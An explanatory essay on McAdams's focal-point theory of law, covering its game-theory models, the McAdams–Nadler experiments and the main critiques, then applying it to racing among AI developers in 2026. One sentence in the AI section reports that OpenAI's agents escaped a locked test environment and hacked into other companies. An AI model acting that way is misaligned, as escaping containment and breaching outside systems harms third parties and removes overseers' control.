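# McAdams's focal-point theory of law and the coordinating effect of AI regulation

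## How can a law change behaviour without punishing anyone?

The focal-point theory of law describes how legal rules influence behaviour apart from their penalties. According to the theory, a public rule changes what people expect of one another, and people who want to avoid a clash then follow it out of self-interest. Richard McAdams, a law professor at the University of Chicago, set it out in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) and developed it in his book *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), which also presents a second theory, about the information laws convey. Both theories are relevant to artificial intelligence because some AI rules, including the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, have weak penalties or none.

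Scholars usually explain obedience to law in one of two ways. Economists point to deterrence, meaning that people obey to avoid fines and prison. Sociologists point to legitimacy, the belief that an authority ought to be obeyed. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, describes the first as an external price and the second as an internal taste. McAdams accepts both explanations but argues that they leave something out. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, he gives the example of a one-way street sign. A driver who ignores the sign risks a head-on collision with drivers who follow it, which is reason enough to obey, whatever the driver thinks of the police or the city council. McAdams calls this kind of influence expressive. In the 2000 article he claims only that his colleagues in law and economics had ignored it, not that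 it matters more than penalties.

### The games behind the theory

The argument rests on a few simple models from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no one would gain by changing only their own choice.

The best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor questions two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves three; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so both confess, though both would serve less time if neither did. A penalty for confessing could change this result, but an announcement alone could not, because neither suspect's choice depends on what the other will do.

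In a coordination game, each player's best choice depends on what the other does. An example is a prosecutor who will release two suspects if they give the same alibi and jail both if they don't. Any shared alibi will work, so there are several equilibria, and the suspects' only difficulty is guessing which alibi the other will give.

McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, complains that legal scholars see the prisoner's dilemma everywhere. He counted more than 3,000 law review articles that mention it and 243 that mention any of three common coordination games. One of the three is the assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and otherwise prefers to defect. In the traditional example, two hunters can take a stag together, worth 4 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets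 nothing, so a hunter should try for the stag only if the other is more than 75% likely to do the same.

The other two are mixed-motive games, in which the parties prefer different equilibria but both want to avoid some outcome. In the mild version, called the battle of the sexes, two people want to meet but each favours a different place. In the harsher version, called Hawk-Dove or Chicken, each party wants to insist while the other yields, and both fare worst if both insist.

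Small changes in payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game. If betraying a cooperative partner becomes slightly less rewarding than cooperating with them, the dilemma becomes an assurance game. If mutual defection becomes slightly worse than being the only one to cooperate, the dilemma becomes Hawk-Dove. McAdams infers from this that coordination problems are probably about as common as dilemmas. The inference is loose, since real payoffs may not lie near the boundary between games, but it means that anyone applying the theory has to establish first which game the parties are playing.

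### Focal points and common knowledge

People solve coordination problems far more often than they would by chance. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this in *The Strategy of Conflict* with informal questionnaires, which McAdams takes as his starting point. Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. Over half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. When he asked people to call heads or tails to try to match a partner, 86% called heads.

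Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out so that each party expects the others to choose it. Logic alone gives no reason to choose Grand Central over the Empire State Building, but Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven and thought of the station as the landmark they all shared.

A focal point has to stand out to everyone who is trying to coordinate, and each person has to expect the others to act on it. Suppose two shoppers lose each other in a department store with an entrance on each of three floors. If one remembers that the second-floor entrance is the busiest, that helps only if the other remembers it too, expects the first to act on it, and so on. Philosophers call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Nobody reasons through an endless series, and McAdams thinks it is enough that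 people hold the first expectation or two and have some reason to believe the rest. A conspicuous notice supplies that reason, because whoever reads it can see that others are reading it too. Schelling imagined a sign on which the store's management suggests that separated shoppers meet at the information booth. It would probably work even on shoppers who had never agreed to follow signs and had no opinion of the management.

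McAdams treated law as a notice of this kind. Earlier writers had touched on the idea, but he knew of no one who had applied it systematically.

### From a public rule to a change in conduct

The simplest case is a road where no custom yet governs which side to use. Two drivers who both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, pass safely and score 0. If they choose differently, they risk a crash and score −20 each. Now the government proclaims that drivers should keep left. It publicises the proclamation widely, but everybody knows that it never enforces proclamations. The proclamation picks out one of the two equilibria. Each driver has heard it and supposes that the others have too, so each thinks the others more likely to keep left. Once drivers expect oncoming traffic to keep left, McAdams argues, self-interest leads them to keep left too.

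McAdams acknowledges that this point would be minor if it held only where people do not care which outcome they get, but the theory becomes interesting where their interests conflict. His leading example, again from Schelling, is a traffic jam at an intersection with no police officer. A bystander steps into the road, holds up a palm to one car and waves the other through. Nobody appointed the bystander, who cannot fine anyone, but most drivers comply because the driver facing the palm now expects the other car to move.

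McAdams models this as Hawk-Dove, with the following payoffs for each party:

| | The other yields | The other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 1 | 0 |
| **Insist** | 2 | −2 |

Let *q* be the chance that the other party insists. A party that yields gets 1 if the other yields and 0 if the other insists, an average of 1 − *q*. A party that insists gets 2 if the other yields and −2 if the other insists, an average of 2 − 4*q*. Yielding is better when 1 − *q* is greater than 2 − 4*q*, which means *q* is above one third. At *q* = 0.4, yielding is worth 0.6 on average and insisting 0.4.

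So the bystander only has to persuade the held driver that the chance of the other car going is more than one in three. That threshold depends on the payoffs, which McAdams chose for illustration. If each party lost 1 instead of 2 in a clash, the threshold would be one half, so the less the parties fear a collision, the more convincing the signal has to be.

The parties can gain from a signal. Without one, strangers in this model tend towards a state in which each insists a third of the time, so they clash in one encounter out of nine and average two thirds of a point each. If everyone follows the signal and each person is favoured half the time, the average rises to 1 point. But a person who has to yield more than two thirds of the time under the rule would do better without it, so an effective focal rule can still be unfair.

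### The smoking ban

McAdams's longest example is a ban on smoking in a public place. A smoker and a nonsmoker who are strangers each want their way, but both want to avoid an embarrassing scene. If nothing else suggests which of them will give way, a ban leads the smoker to expect an objection and the nonsmoker to expect that objecting will succeed. The smoker then puts the cigarette away to avoid a confrontation with the nonsmoker, whose behaviour the state has influenced without sending an inspector.

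The harder case is one where a custom already exists. Suppose that smokers in an airport have always smoked and nonsmokers have always put up with it. A new sign without enforcement gives nobody an obvious reason to expect this to change, and nonsmokers do better to keep quiet as long as more than a third of smokers keep insisting on smoking.

McAdams replies that a custom lasts only because past behaviour is itself a focal point. People repeat what they did yesterday because they expect everyone else to. A new law creates a rival focal point, and which of the two prevails is an empirical question. He uses a thought experiment, without data from airports, to suggest how authorities could improve the law's chances. Fifty passengers, ten of them smokers, are in a hall with 100 seats, and the airport marks the 25 seats farthest from the gate as no-smoking. Nonsmokers who mind the smoke sit there,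 while smokers have no reason to, since better seats are free. Everyone in the section soon appears to be obeying the rule, although nobody has given anything up yet. Passengers can then reasonably doubt that the old custom applies there. Some nonsmokers begin to object to the occasional smoker, and smokers begin to comply. The airport can enlarge the section in stages until it covers the building.

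The marked seats also illustrate what McAdams calls labelling and clarifying. People can build a custom only on a distinction they all perceive the same way. Drivers might like a custom of yielding to traffic on the larger road, but road widths vary by degrees, so drivers would misjudge them and collide. If the government puts green poles at every intersection where the widths differ substantially, the custom becomes workable. Legal definitions of a "parent" or a "merchant" may similarly give people a shared distinction to use in private dealings.

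### Weak penalties

Most laws do have penalties, though often weak ones, and McAdams thinks expression can matter there too. His example is a landlord who enters a tenant's home at all hours. At first, the tenant would lose 5 in a confrontation and the landlord only 1, while either would lose 2 by backing down. The landlord therefore insists whatever the tenant does. A new law then lets tenants sue. Lawsuits are slow and uncertain, so the law only evens out the losses, and each side would now lose 3 in a confrontation.

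That penalty is too weak to make the landlord back down in every case, but it turns the dispute into a Hawk-Dove game, in which each side prefers to yield if it expects the other to insist. The game has two equilibria: landlords stay out, or tenants put up with them. The law may move the parties towards the first by publicly naming it. On this account, the weak penalty creates a coordination problem and the public statement resolves it, so together they can achieve what neither would achieve alone.

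### Why law, and not just any announcement

A newspaper story or a shop sign can create a focal point too. McAdams gives three reasons why law often does it better.

Publicity helps make a law a focal point. Governments advertise their rules, the press reports the fights over them, and the possibility of a penalty gives people a motive to find out what the rules are. A law may also stand out because it is the only official statement on a question. If hundreds of people recommend three rival systems of measurement, one more private recommendation changes nothing, but a single official proclamation may draw attention. This advantage depends on the state endorsing only one system. If several local governments endorsed different systems and only one religious leader spoke up, the leader's choice might become the focal one.

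The last reason is the reputation of officials, an idea McAdams takes from the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Eric Posner. People have reason to follow an official who reliably predicts what everyone will do. McAdams doubts that judges are especially good at prediction, and suggests that the reputation comes from the other two advantages, that officials' announcements are public and distinctive. People tend to follow such announcements, which makes the officials look like good forecasters, so people pay closer attention the next time.

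McAdams's clearest historical case is medieval Iceland, which for several hundred years had working courts but no sheriffs or police to carry out their judgments. A plaintiff who won had to rally relatives and carry out the ruling, by force if necessary. The historian William Miller found that a judgment still made it easier for the winner to gather allies and easier for the loser's potential allies to stay at home. McAdams argues that both families learned from a ruling which side would fight and which would back down, even if each remained certain that it was in the right. He concedes that the full explanation is "undoubtedly complex", and respect for the courts could have produced much the same pattern. The judgments were also still backed by violence, though it came from kin instead of the state.

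### Law as information

In McAdams's second theory, the information theory, law changes behaviour through what people believe about the world, whereas in the focal-point theory it does so through what they expect others to do. The information theory can therefore apply to someone who is alone.

Passing a law can reveal what lawmakers believe about a risk and what the public disapproves of. McAdams and Dhammika Dharmapala drew on the Condorcet jury theorem, a result in probability, to explain the first effect. If many people judge a question independently, and each is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. A legislature's vote that smoke is harmful may therefore be evidence that it is. Legislators also usually have a sense of voters' attitudes, so a new ban may show smokers that disapproval of smoking is wider than they had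 supposed, and people will go to some trouble to avoid disapproval, even when it is unspoken.

The two theories can reinforce each other. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, McAdams said that a nonsmoker who learns from a ban that second-hand smoke is dangerous may be readier to confront smokers, and that smokers may then expect more confrontation. This makes evidence hard to interpret, since a drop in smoking after an unenforced ban could come from either mechanism. The theories also depend on different conditions. According to Gulati's *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of the 2015 book, law has expressive power where it helps people coordinate their expectations or gives them credible information, particularly about risks. A rule on which side to drive doesn't need to provide credible information about risks, because either side is as good as the other.

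### Where the focal effect fails

According to McAdams, the focal-point effect disappears for anyone who prefers to insist on getting their way whatever others do. Some people, he told his Chicago audience, "are happy to get in a shouting match", and only penalties or legitimacy will change their behaviour. The same is true of everyone in a prisoner's dilemma. It can also be true at times of people who usually cooperate, such as a driver who crosses the centre line to grab a good parking space because much of the risk falls on someone else. McAdams therefore predicts only some compliance without penalties, and does not say it will be as much as society needs.

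Fear can stop a focal point from working even when everyone wants to coordinate. If pilots had only an unenforced proclamation to keep their flight paths apart, many might refuse to fly, because one failure of coordination would kill them. The same problem arises in an assurance game when a party that cooperates alone fares very badly.

The remaining limits concern the rule itself. People are often ignorant of the law or mistaken about it, and a rule cannot align their expectations if they have not heard of it or doubt that others have. If a rule depends on an unclear distinction, each side may believe that it is the one entitled to insist, and fights can start among people who all mean to follow the rule. An established convention may also outweigh a new rule. McAdams expects that where everybody already drives on the right, an unenforced proclamation to drive on the left would probably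 change nothing. Drivers respect the painted line down the middle of a road with no officer in sight, but not if it leaves one lane too narrow for a car.

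## How strong is the evidence, and what do critics say?

In 2000 McAdams had no experiments on law to cite, so he relied on studies of messages in simple coordination games, whose support he called "indirect and speculative". Most of the direct evidence since then comes from three experiments he ran with Janice Nadler, a law professor at Northwestern University. The results support the theory, but less strongly than they appear to from the headline percentages, and other researchers' work on unequal payoffs gives reason for doubt.

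### Messages that players could ignore

The claim that most needs testing is that a mere announcement can change how people behave when their interests conflict. McAdams and Nadler tested it in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2003 working paper, published in a journal in 2005). They recruited 103 undergraduates, most of whom played Hawk-Dove for money. If both players yielded, each earned $1. If only one yielded, that player earned nothing and the other earned $2. If both insisted, each lost $1. Each student played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent, and the instructions did not mention law.

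Some groups played without any message. In others, the experimenter spun a pointer before each round, and it landed on one of the two equilibria, indicating which player in each pair should insist and which should yield. In a third set of groups, a student drawn by lot wrote the message on a blackboard. In a fourth, the students who had scored best on a quiz about a recent state election wrote it. The experimenters told all the players that they could ignore the message. They secretly gave the students who wrote messages the text to write, so that every group received a comparable sequence, and paid those students according to how many pairs complied.

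Players chose the named action 65% of the time with the spinner, 74% with the randomly drawn leader and 76% with the quiz winner. Without a message, they chose the corresponding action 51% of the time, about what chance would give. The increase over no message was statistically reliable for all three. The quiz winner also had a reliably larger effect than the spinner (p = 0.043, meaning that if the two worked equally well, a gap this large would appear only about 4% of the time). The differences between the random leader and the spinner (p = 0.129) and between the two kinds of leader were not reliable. A spinner that everyone could see was random therefore produced more than half of the quiz winner's effect just by pointing to an action.

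These percentages count individuals. If players decide independently, a 76% rate means that both members of a pair follow the message only about 58% of the time. For the spinner, the figure is about 42%, compared with 26% without a message. The messages helped, but many pairs still failed to coordinate.

The spinner result is the best single piece of evidence for the theory, because nobody has a duty to obey a spinner. But the researchers assigned whole sessions to each condition, with only two sessions per condition, so habits that happened to form within one group could explain part of the difference. Their statistics accounted for repeated choices by the same player but not for these group habits.

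The other weakness is that McAdams and Nadler did not test whether the messages changed what players expected each other to do. In the theory, people follow an announcement because they expect others to follow it. McAdams and Nadler acknowledge that a message might instead work simply by making a player think of one option first. They think this is less likely, since earlier research found that people who want to coordinate do reason about what others will notice.

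In McAdams and Nadler's questionnaire, players rated the fairness of opponents who followed the message at 5.3 on average on a seven-point scale, against 4.5 for those who ignored it. They also resented opponents who insisted after being told to yield. McAdams and Nadler suggest that coordination itself can create a feeling of obligation, as people come to feel bound to do whatever others expect. If so, even using a spinner may not have kept something like legitimacy out of the experiment.

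McAdams and Nadler also discuss an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld in which groups of three decided whether to pay into a shared fund. A deduction for holding back was too small to make contributing profitable, but contributions were three times as high when the players had voted for it as when there was no deduction or the experimenters imposed it. McAdams and Nadler argue that some players wanted to contribute if others did, which makes the situation an assurance game for them, and that a vote for the deduction revealed an intention to contribute, while an imposed deduction did not.

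### From a spinner to a legal rule

*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) then added law to the experiment. In it, 361 online volunteers imagined that someone had stolen their kitten and sold it to a stranger, Morgan, who knew nothing of the theft. The volunteer and Morgan had to decide at the same moment whether to insist on having the cat or give in. Some participants read that no court had ever settled the question. Others read that the law clearly favoured Morgan, but that a lawsuit would cost both sides too much. All read that the police and the courts would take no action.

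When law is mentioned, people may give in out of respect for it rather than because of a focal effect. To separate the two, McAdams and Nadler wrote two versions of the story that differed in what happened if both sides insisted. In the Hawk-Dove version, the cat went to a faraway shelter and might die, an outcome the instructions valued at −$200 for each side. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the cat went to a responsible owner far away, an outcome valued at $50, and insisting paid better whatever Morgan did. Respect for law could lead people to give in under either version, but a focal effect could arise only in the Hawk-Dove version, where the best choice depended on what Morgan would do. McAdams and Nadler reasoned that if law had a larger effect in that version, the difference must be a focal effect.

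Their second experiment applied the same logic to a contract negotiation. Ninety-two law students imagined that only the remedy for a breach remained open, and that each side preferred a different one. In the battle-of-the-sexes version, both sides would rather accept the other's remedy than lose the contract, while in the prisoner's dilemma version, both would rather lose the contract. For some students, the law made the other side's preferred remedy the default. The parties could freely replace this default, so it carried no threat of a penalty.

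| Share insisting on their own preference | Law silent | Law favours the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat, Hawk-Dove** | 44% | 27% |
| **Cat, prisoner's dilemma** | 66% | 64% |
| **Contract, battle of the sexes** | 72% | 42% |
| **Contract, prisoner's dilemma** | 90% | 78% |

In the cat experiment, the fall from 44% to 27% was statistically significant, but the difference in law's effect between the two games was not (p = 0.12). The design depends on that comparison, so the result suggests a focal effect without establishing one. McAdams and Nadler attribute the nonsignificant result to low statistical power. They also report that in a pilot, about a fifth of people misread the prisoner's dilemma story as a game where they should yield to an insistent Morgan, which would have narrowed the gap between the games. In the contract experiment, the difference between games was significant (p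 < 0.05), but each group had only about 23 people, all law students.

The choices in both experiments were hypothetical. The comparison also assumes that respect for law would have the same effect in both games, although obeying costs more in a prisoner's dilemma. At the dollar values in the story, if a participant thought Morgan was 60% likely to insist, giving in would cost them nothing on average in the Hawk-Dove version and $150 in the prisoner's dilemma. A mild respect for law could therefore change the decision in Hawk-Dove but not in the prisoner's dilemma, without changing what the participant expected Morgan to do. Asking participants what they expected would help to separate the effect of respect for law from that of changed expectations.

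The law influenced participants who said they had calculated the best outcome or put the cat first, but the 97 who said they had chosen what they deserved paid almost no attention to it, even when insisting on their claim put the cat's life at risk. McAdams had said that announcements would not influence people who insist on getting their way whatever others do. Such people may have made up more than a quarter of the sample in this dispute.

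### When one side gains more

Recommendations work very well when players don't care which equilibrium they reach. In *Credible assignments in coordination games*, Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) gave pairs of players three equally good ways to coordinate. A suggestion from the experimenters raised coordination from 40% to 98%. McAdams also cites a four-person game in which non-binding signals from a randomly chosen leader raised coordination from 17.8% to 78.9%.

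Recommendations also help in assurance games, where everyone prefers the same equilibrium but reaching it is risky. In the experiment reported in *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, most players missed the better outcome without a recommendation and most reached it with one. Recommendations worked equally well whether they were common knowledge or only nearly so, which supports McAdams's view that people can coordinate without the full endless series of expectations about each other's expectations.

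Focal points are less reliable when the parties want different equilibria. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that players coordinated well on an option with a conspicuous label when both earned the same, but often failed when their payoffs differed even slightly. In the simplest games, a payoff difference of about 2% reduced coordination below the rate expected from random choice.

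That result is awkward for the theory, because McAdams and Nadler had assumed the opposite about small conflicts. In their 2008 article, they imagine two people who each win about $100 if they name the same whole number. One gets an extra dollar if the number is odd, and the other gets an extra dollar if it is even. McAdams and Nadler expected both to name the number one, since the conflict was trivial compared with the need to match. They may be right about that game, because a player who abandons the obvious number has almost no hope of a match. But the assumption failed in a game with only two options, where a player who abandons the obvious one still has a fair chance of matching.

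Parravano and Poulsen found in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (2015) that raising the stakes improved coordination on the conspicuous option when payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. With unequal payoffs, coordination stayed close to the level theory predicts for players who choose at random in the best available proportions. In 2021, Stefan Penczynski and colleagues divided the payoffs to highlight what players had in common. Coordination improved when the common part was very conspicuous, but conflicting interests still reduced it.

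The spinner may have worked in a game that paid one player $2 and the other nothing partly because it gave each player a role. Crawford and colleagues' players saw only labels, with no recommendation about what to do. It may also have helped that the spinner favoured different players from round to round, so someone who yielded could hope to win soon afterwards. If that hope matters, a rule will coordinate people better when its burdens rotate, as they do at a traffic light, than when the same party has to give way every time.

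The more recent evidence on recommendations is also mixed. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the 'Greater Good'*, designed a policy to increase group welfare by giving people a recommendation instead of full information. In an online experiment with 2,600 people, it did no better than giving them full information. The experiment concerned uncertainty about private benefits more than coordination, so it doesn't refute McAdams, but it shows that a recommendation that works in a model may not work on people.

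### Evidence outside the laboratory

Field evidence is scarce. As McAdams and Nadler explain, a real law usually stands out partly because of its penalties and legitimacy, so researchers have trouble measuring the focal effect separately. Their main real-world example is an earlier study by McAdams and Tom Ginsburg of the International Court of Justice, which has no police to enforce its judgments. Ginsburg and McAdams found that states were most likely to comply in cases that required coordination. The theory predicts this pattern, but disputes don't reach the court at random, and those that call for coordination may be easier to settle for other reasons.

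In the best-known field study of weak penalties, the economist Patricia Funk found that turnout fell in Swiss cantons that abolished their fines for not voting, even though the fines had been symbolic. This is good evidence that law can have an expressive effect, but it does little to support the focal-point theory, because citizens don't need to coordinate with their neighbours on whether to vote. Information about what others approve of, or a sense of civic duty, is a more plausible explanation.

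Gulati raises a doubt about the theory using its favourite example, traffic. The same stop signs exist around the world but work much better in some places than in others. In Gulati's hometown in India, drivers treat them as suggestions, and a driver who came to a full stop would probably cause an accident because nobody behind would expect it. McAdams can answer that an established custom of not stopping is the stronger focal point there. That is consistent with the theory but doesn't explain why drivers follow the sign in one country and the custom in another. Gulati lists possible reasons, including police bribery and distrust of the state's judgment, and proposes testing them by comparing Indian states that differ in government quality and enforcement.

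McAdams and Nadler suggest more modest fieldwork. A researcher could look for disputes in which people would rather give in than fight, expect the other side to act on the law, and don't fear a penalty or see the law as legitimate. If these people still comply, the law's effect as a focal point is the most likely remaining explanation.

### Can the theory explain too much?

One worry is that the theory can explain any outcome after the fact. If drivers obey a stop sign, the sign was focal, and if they don't, something else was. Posner, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, recalls that the game-theory models of social norms that law professors built in the 1990s "seemed to be able to explain too much". The models could show that cooperation was consistent with rational behaviour, but not that rational people would cooperate. Posner was describing the earlier literature, and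 he praises McAdams's book for carefully exploring the limits of what governments can do. But the complaint still applies to anyone who identifies the game or the focal point after seeing the result.

The design of McAdams and Nadler's 2008 study is in effect their reply. They fixed the game in advance and predicted that law would reduce insisting less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other version, so an equal drop in both would have proved them wrong. Few applications of the theory to real laws have included a prediction that could fail in this way.

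Another criticism is that McAdams gives government too much credit. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson showed that people often keep order among themselves without law, and sometimes without knowing what the law is. McAdams concedes that drivers would eventually settle on one side of the road by themselves, and claims only that law can get them there sooner and can sometimes upset an existing convention. In the 2008 article, he and Nadler go further and "make no special claim for law", since the leaders of a social movement can create focal points too. They add that when a lawsuit would cost both sides more than giving in, a new legal right may change nothing, because people still expect the old behaviour. These concessions make the theory more believable, but the advantage of an official announcement over a private one still has to be shown case by case.

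### Is the focal effect just coercion?

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues in *The Force of Law* (2015) that people rarely obey law without some form of coercion. If a smoking ban works because smokers fear confrontation or their neighbours' disapproval, Schauer would say that the state has outsourced its coercion to private people. Nadler, in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, replies that this broadens "coercion" to cover almost all social influence. A driver who stops to avoid a collision is responding to what other drivers will do, and Nadler thinks it makes no sense to call that legal coercion.

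Part of this dispute is about what counts as coercion, and a government that wants compliance without paying for inspectors may not care about the label. But Schauer also makes a factual claim, that people seldom set aside their own moral or policy judgment because the law disagrees with it, and Nadler thinks this is probably true. For example, a doctor who strongly believes in assisted suicide refrains from it because of the penalty. Nadler replies that such cases are memorable but unusual, and that most law governs matters on which people have no strong opinion. Both sides therefore expect penalties to be the main reason people comply with a rule that goes against their firm convictions.

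Nadler also amends McAdams's account by arguing that people learn what a law means, and how to feel about it, partly from the groups they belong to. Two groups could therefore form different expectations from the same announcement.

### Rules that favour the wrong side

A successful focal point can also do harm. Gulati points out that a government may endorse an inferior standard, such as a type of mobile-phone technology, in a market where everyone wants to use what others use. People would coordinate on the worse standard, which could then be hard to replace.

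Wax (2000), in *Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms*, accepts McAdams's mechanism but argues that it does little for people on the losing side of an unequal relationship. Drivers change places: whoever yields today may go first tomorrow. Men and women, or members of different races, generally cannot. People also notice sex and race without any help from law, so conventions form around them spontaneously. Unequal payoffs then push those conventions in one direction, as in this example from Wax, where the party with less to lose from a fight appears as the stronger one:

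| | Weaker party | Stronger party |
|---|---|---|
| **Both yield** | 8 | 5 |
| **Yields while the other insists** | 5 | 2 |
| **Insists while the other yields** | 12 | 15 |
| **Both insist** | −10 | −2 |

In the traffic example, the weaker party does better by yielding once it thinks the other is more than 21% likely to insist, while the threshold for the stronger party is 71%. An announcement in favour of the stronger party therefore has to change expectations very little, whereas one in favour of the weaker party has to change them a great deal. The focal effect may entrench an unfair convention more easily than it overturns one.

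Once the convention is that the weaker party yields, a weaker party that stops yielding on its own loses 10 instead of gaining 5. McAdams's account of the smoking ban relies on "cranks", nonsmokers who mind confrontation so little that they are the first to object. Wax doubts that this will work where the people with the most to gain from a change also risk the most by attempting it. Wax proposes instead that morally outraged people on the losing side accept the losses, and that law can encourage them to do so. This may be closer to how social movements behave, but it depends on moral feelings, which McAdams had tried to do without.

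Wax also points out that in Hawk-Dove, the outcome in which both sides yield is not an equilibrium, because either side would gain by insisting while the other yields. An announcement can therefore change which side wins, but a lasting compromise requires a change in the payoffs.

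## When could a weakly enforced rule coordinate AI developers or states?

McAdams built his theory on examples involving drivers, smokers and landlords. Applying it to AI developers requires knowing which game they are playing, which depends mostly on whether a developer would still race ahead if it felt sure that its rivals would slow down. A rule that only changes expectations cannot help if the developer would still race, but it might be enough otherwise.

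### An illustration with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between racing and holding back, which means building more powerful models only as fast as they can make them safe. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each developer gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. One that holds back alone gets 0, because it loses customers to its rival and the world is not much safer. The table shows how the game changes with the payoff from racing while the other developer holds back.

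| A developer's payoff | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race, with a small prize for racing alone** | 3 | 2 |
| **Race, with a large prize for racing alone** | 5 | 2 |
| **Race, with the large prize and a penalty of 1.5** | 3.5 | 0.5 |

If *p* is the chance that the other developer holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average. With the small prize, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better once *p* is above two thirds. In this assurance game, if each developer puts the chance at 60%, both race, although both would rather hold back together. A credible public rule that raised their estimates to 70% would lead both to hold back without any fine.

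With the large prize, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for any *p*. Even a developer certain of its rival's restraint gains by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so changing a developer's expectations about its rival does not make restraint the better choice.

A penalty of 1.5 lowers the value of racing to 0.5 + 3*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. This turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which a public rule can lead both developers to hold back, although a developer that expects its rival to race would still race. McAdams's landlord and tenant were in a similar position. In this example, a penalty below 1 leaves the dilemma in place, and one above 2 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. These are average penalties, so a regulator that catches only half of all violations would need a fine of more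 than 2 to have any effect on the choice.

More rivals make coordination harder. Suppose a developer has three rivals, and any one of them could spoil the benefits of restraint by racing. If the rivals decide independently, the developer would have to think each one about 87% likely to hold back to reach the two-thirds threshold.

Fear of disaster does not always help either. Suppose developers expect a catastrophe with a payoff of −1 for each of them if everyone races, but think a lone racer would be safe and still get 5. This is a Hawk-Dove game, in which a developer does better by racing if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. A rule requiring everyone to slow down would undermine itself, because a developer that believed others would follow it would race.

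*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) models AI competition and lists five things that make developers more likely to cooperate: more trust that others will cooperate, a larger shared gain from cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a larger shared loss if everyone defects. An unenforced rule mainly affects trust. The other four are payoffs, and changing them usually takes more than announcing a rule.

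### What do developers' statements reveal?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories at publication (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories wanted to prepare a way of slowing down and were not calling for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, but by one rough count that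 thezvi quotes, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which a joint slowdown might make AI safer, but a lab or country that acted alone could lose out to its rivals. Both points are also true of an assurance game. In the example above, developers prefer joint restraint to a joint race and do worst by holding back alone, whichever prize is on offer. The signatories' complaint about "intense competitive pressure" also fits both games. None of this shows whether a lab would keep racing after its rivals had stopped.

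The evidence is mixed on whether a developer would gain more from racing alone than from a shared slowdown. The money at stake suggests that a developer could gain a lot by racing alone. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. But racing may also be dangerous for the developer that does it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, and it paused some of its development. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). If a developer racing alone might lose control of its own models, racing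 could be worth less to it than a shared slowdown.

So the game can change as models become more capable, and labs can disagree about which game they are in. One lab's belief in the large prize can keep the others racing if they know about it.

The strongest public sign of agreement came on 12 September 2026, when leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for it, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Because their statements were public, their agreement was close to common knowledge. But they agreed only on the direction, and Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

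Such statements are also weak evidence of what a lab will do. In both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races gains if its rival holds back, so it has reason to call for restraint whether or not it plans to race. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about assurance games in general. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt. But even a sincere developer could decline to slow down, because in the assurance game it is sensible to keep racing until the others seem likely enough to stop.

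Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of intentions. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whether or not other labs did the same. But either decision could have other motives, and neither requires a lab to slow down.

### Why verification matters

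Drivers at an intersection can see whether the other car has stopped, but AI developers train models inside their own data centres, where rivals can't easily tell whether they are holding back. This secrecy makes racing more attractive, because a developer can race while its rivals keep holding back. It also discourages developers that would like to comply, since they know others could be cheating.

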